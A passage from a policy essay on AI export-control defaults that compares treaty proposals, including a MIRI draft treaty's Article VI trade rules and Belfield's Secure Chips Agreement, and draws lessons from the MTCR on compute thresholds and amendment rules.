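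A mixture therefore works better than any of the four. Closed weights should carry a presumption of denial because nobody can recall them. So should chipmaking equipment bound for places that don't already make advanced chips, because its effects last so long. Officials should review chip exports case by case, based on the recipient and its customers, and report to other suppliers so that they can see a large cluster taking shape.

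### What published proposals choose

Most treaty proposals focus on limiting training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" that includes export controls, licensing schemes and limits on chip production. *Keep the Future Human* would have signatories restrict other countries' access to high-end hardware.

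Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and write licensing defaults into their draft. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China would govern it. The countries that joined would be its Parties. Article VI sets the rules for trade:

| Item | Between Parties | To non-Parties |
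|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption of approval; needs consensus on the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The defaults depend on both the item and the recipient. Under this draft, unlike under the MTCR, joining would make it much easier for a country to get the controlled goods, which Scher and colleagues intend as an incentive. They can accept a presumption of approval between Parties because inspectors would track each chip to a monitored data centre, so the supplier would still have control over how the buyer used it after an approval. They are stricter about equipment because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

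The hypothetical chip sale would face a presumption of approval if the data centre's country had joined and a presumption of denial if it hadn't. If the rival in the equipment sale were China, it would be a Party with a seat on the Council, so the sale would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing. COCOM similarly required every member's consent for the most sensitive exports, but its members were allies deciding what to sell to non-members. The trade rules in Article VI don't mention model weights, so they set no default for the allied ministry's application.

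The draft by Scher and colleagues applies different defaults to domestic permissions as well as to exports. Its technical body could create exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and presume approval of medium-sized training runs for those activities.

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety standards. The agreement would not cover ordinary chips, and Belfield cites an estimate that the covered chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips. A country that failed the assessment could change its rules and ask for a new one.

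Under a condition of this kind, unlike a presumption of denial, a non-compliant country can't win approval by showing an unusually good reason for one shipment, but it knows exactly what it must do to qualify. Belfield acknowledges that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the restriction, and that critics might compare it to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. He also suggests that instead of refusing non-compliant countries, suppliers could send them chips with limited connections to each other, which would be hard to assemble into a large training cluster.

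Belfield's condition applies to countries, so officials would learn little from it about the data centre's tenants. It works best as a first filter, followed by a review of the particular buyer.

### Lessons from the MTCR

Governments that adopt a presumption of denial for AI should publish the grounds for overcoming it, which the MTCR Guidelines don't state. For model weights, governments could require applicants to show a need that remote access can't meet, security that independent testers have checked, and a binding promise from the recipient's government not to copy the weights elsewhere or pass them on. They could also publish a short summary of each decision after a delay, without the buyer's name. Applicants would tailor their applications to the published grounds, but some of that tailoring would be useful if the grounds required real security.

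Thresholds should lapse or change on set dates unless governments renew them. If a control lapses at the deadline, a member that wants to sell can end it by blocking renewal, but if the old figure stays in force, the date achieves nothing. Governments could avoid both problems by agreeing on a schedule in advance. A threshold of 10^26 operations that quadrupled each year would keep pace with a doubling every six months, reaching 4 × 10^26 after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after two. The schedule could still be wrong if the trend changed, so officials would need to check it against tests of actual models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a threshold whenever a new model matches the best earlier results with less computation.

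Such adjustments require a way to amend the rules without unanimity. As a member of both the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia can veto changes to either list, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that it has blocked updates to the Wassenaar list. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the computation threshold without going back through the full parliament. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto that approval, so either country could still prevent a change from lasting.

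A larger group could let a three-quarters majority change technical thresholds but still require unanimity to change the defaults. Outvoted governments might ignore the result, particularly if the arrangement were as informal as the MTCR, but governments already ignore rules they can't amend. The American proposal to change the MTCR's treatment of slow drones stalled, and the United States acted alone. If 27 of the 35 Partners could have approved the change, the proposal would either have passed or visibly failed.
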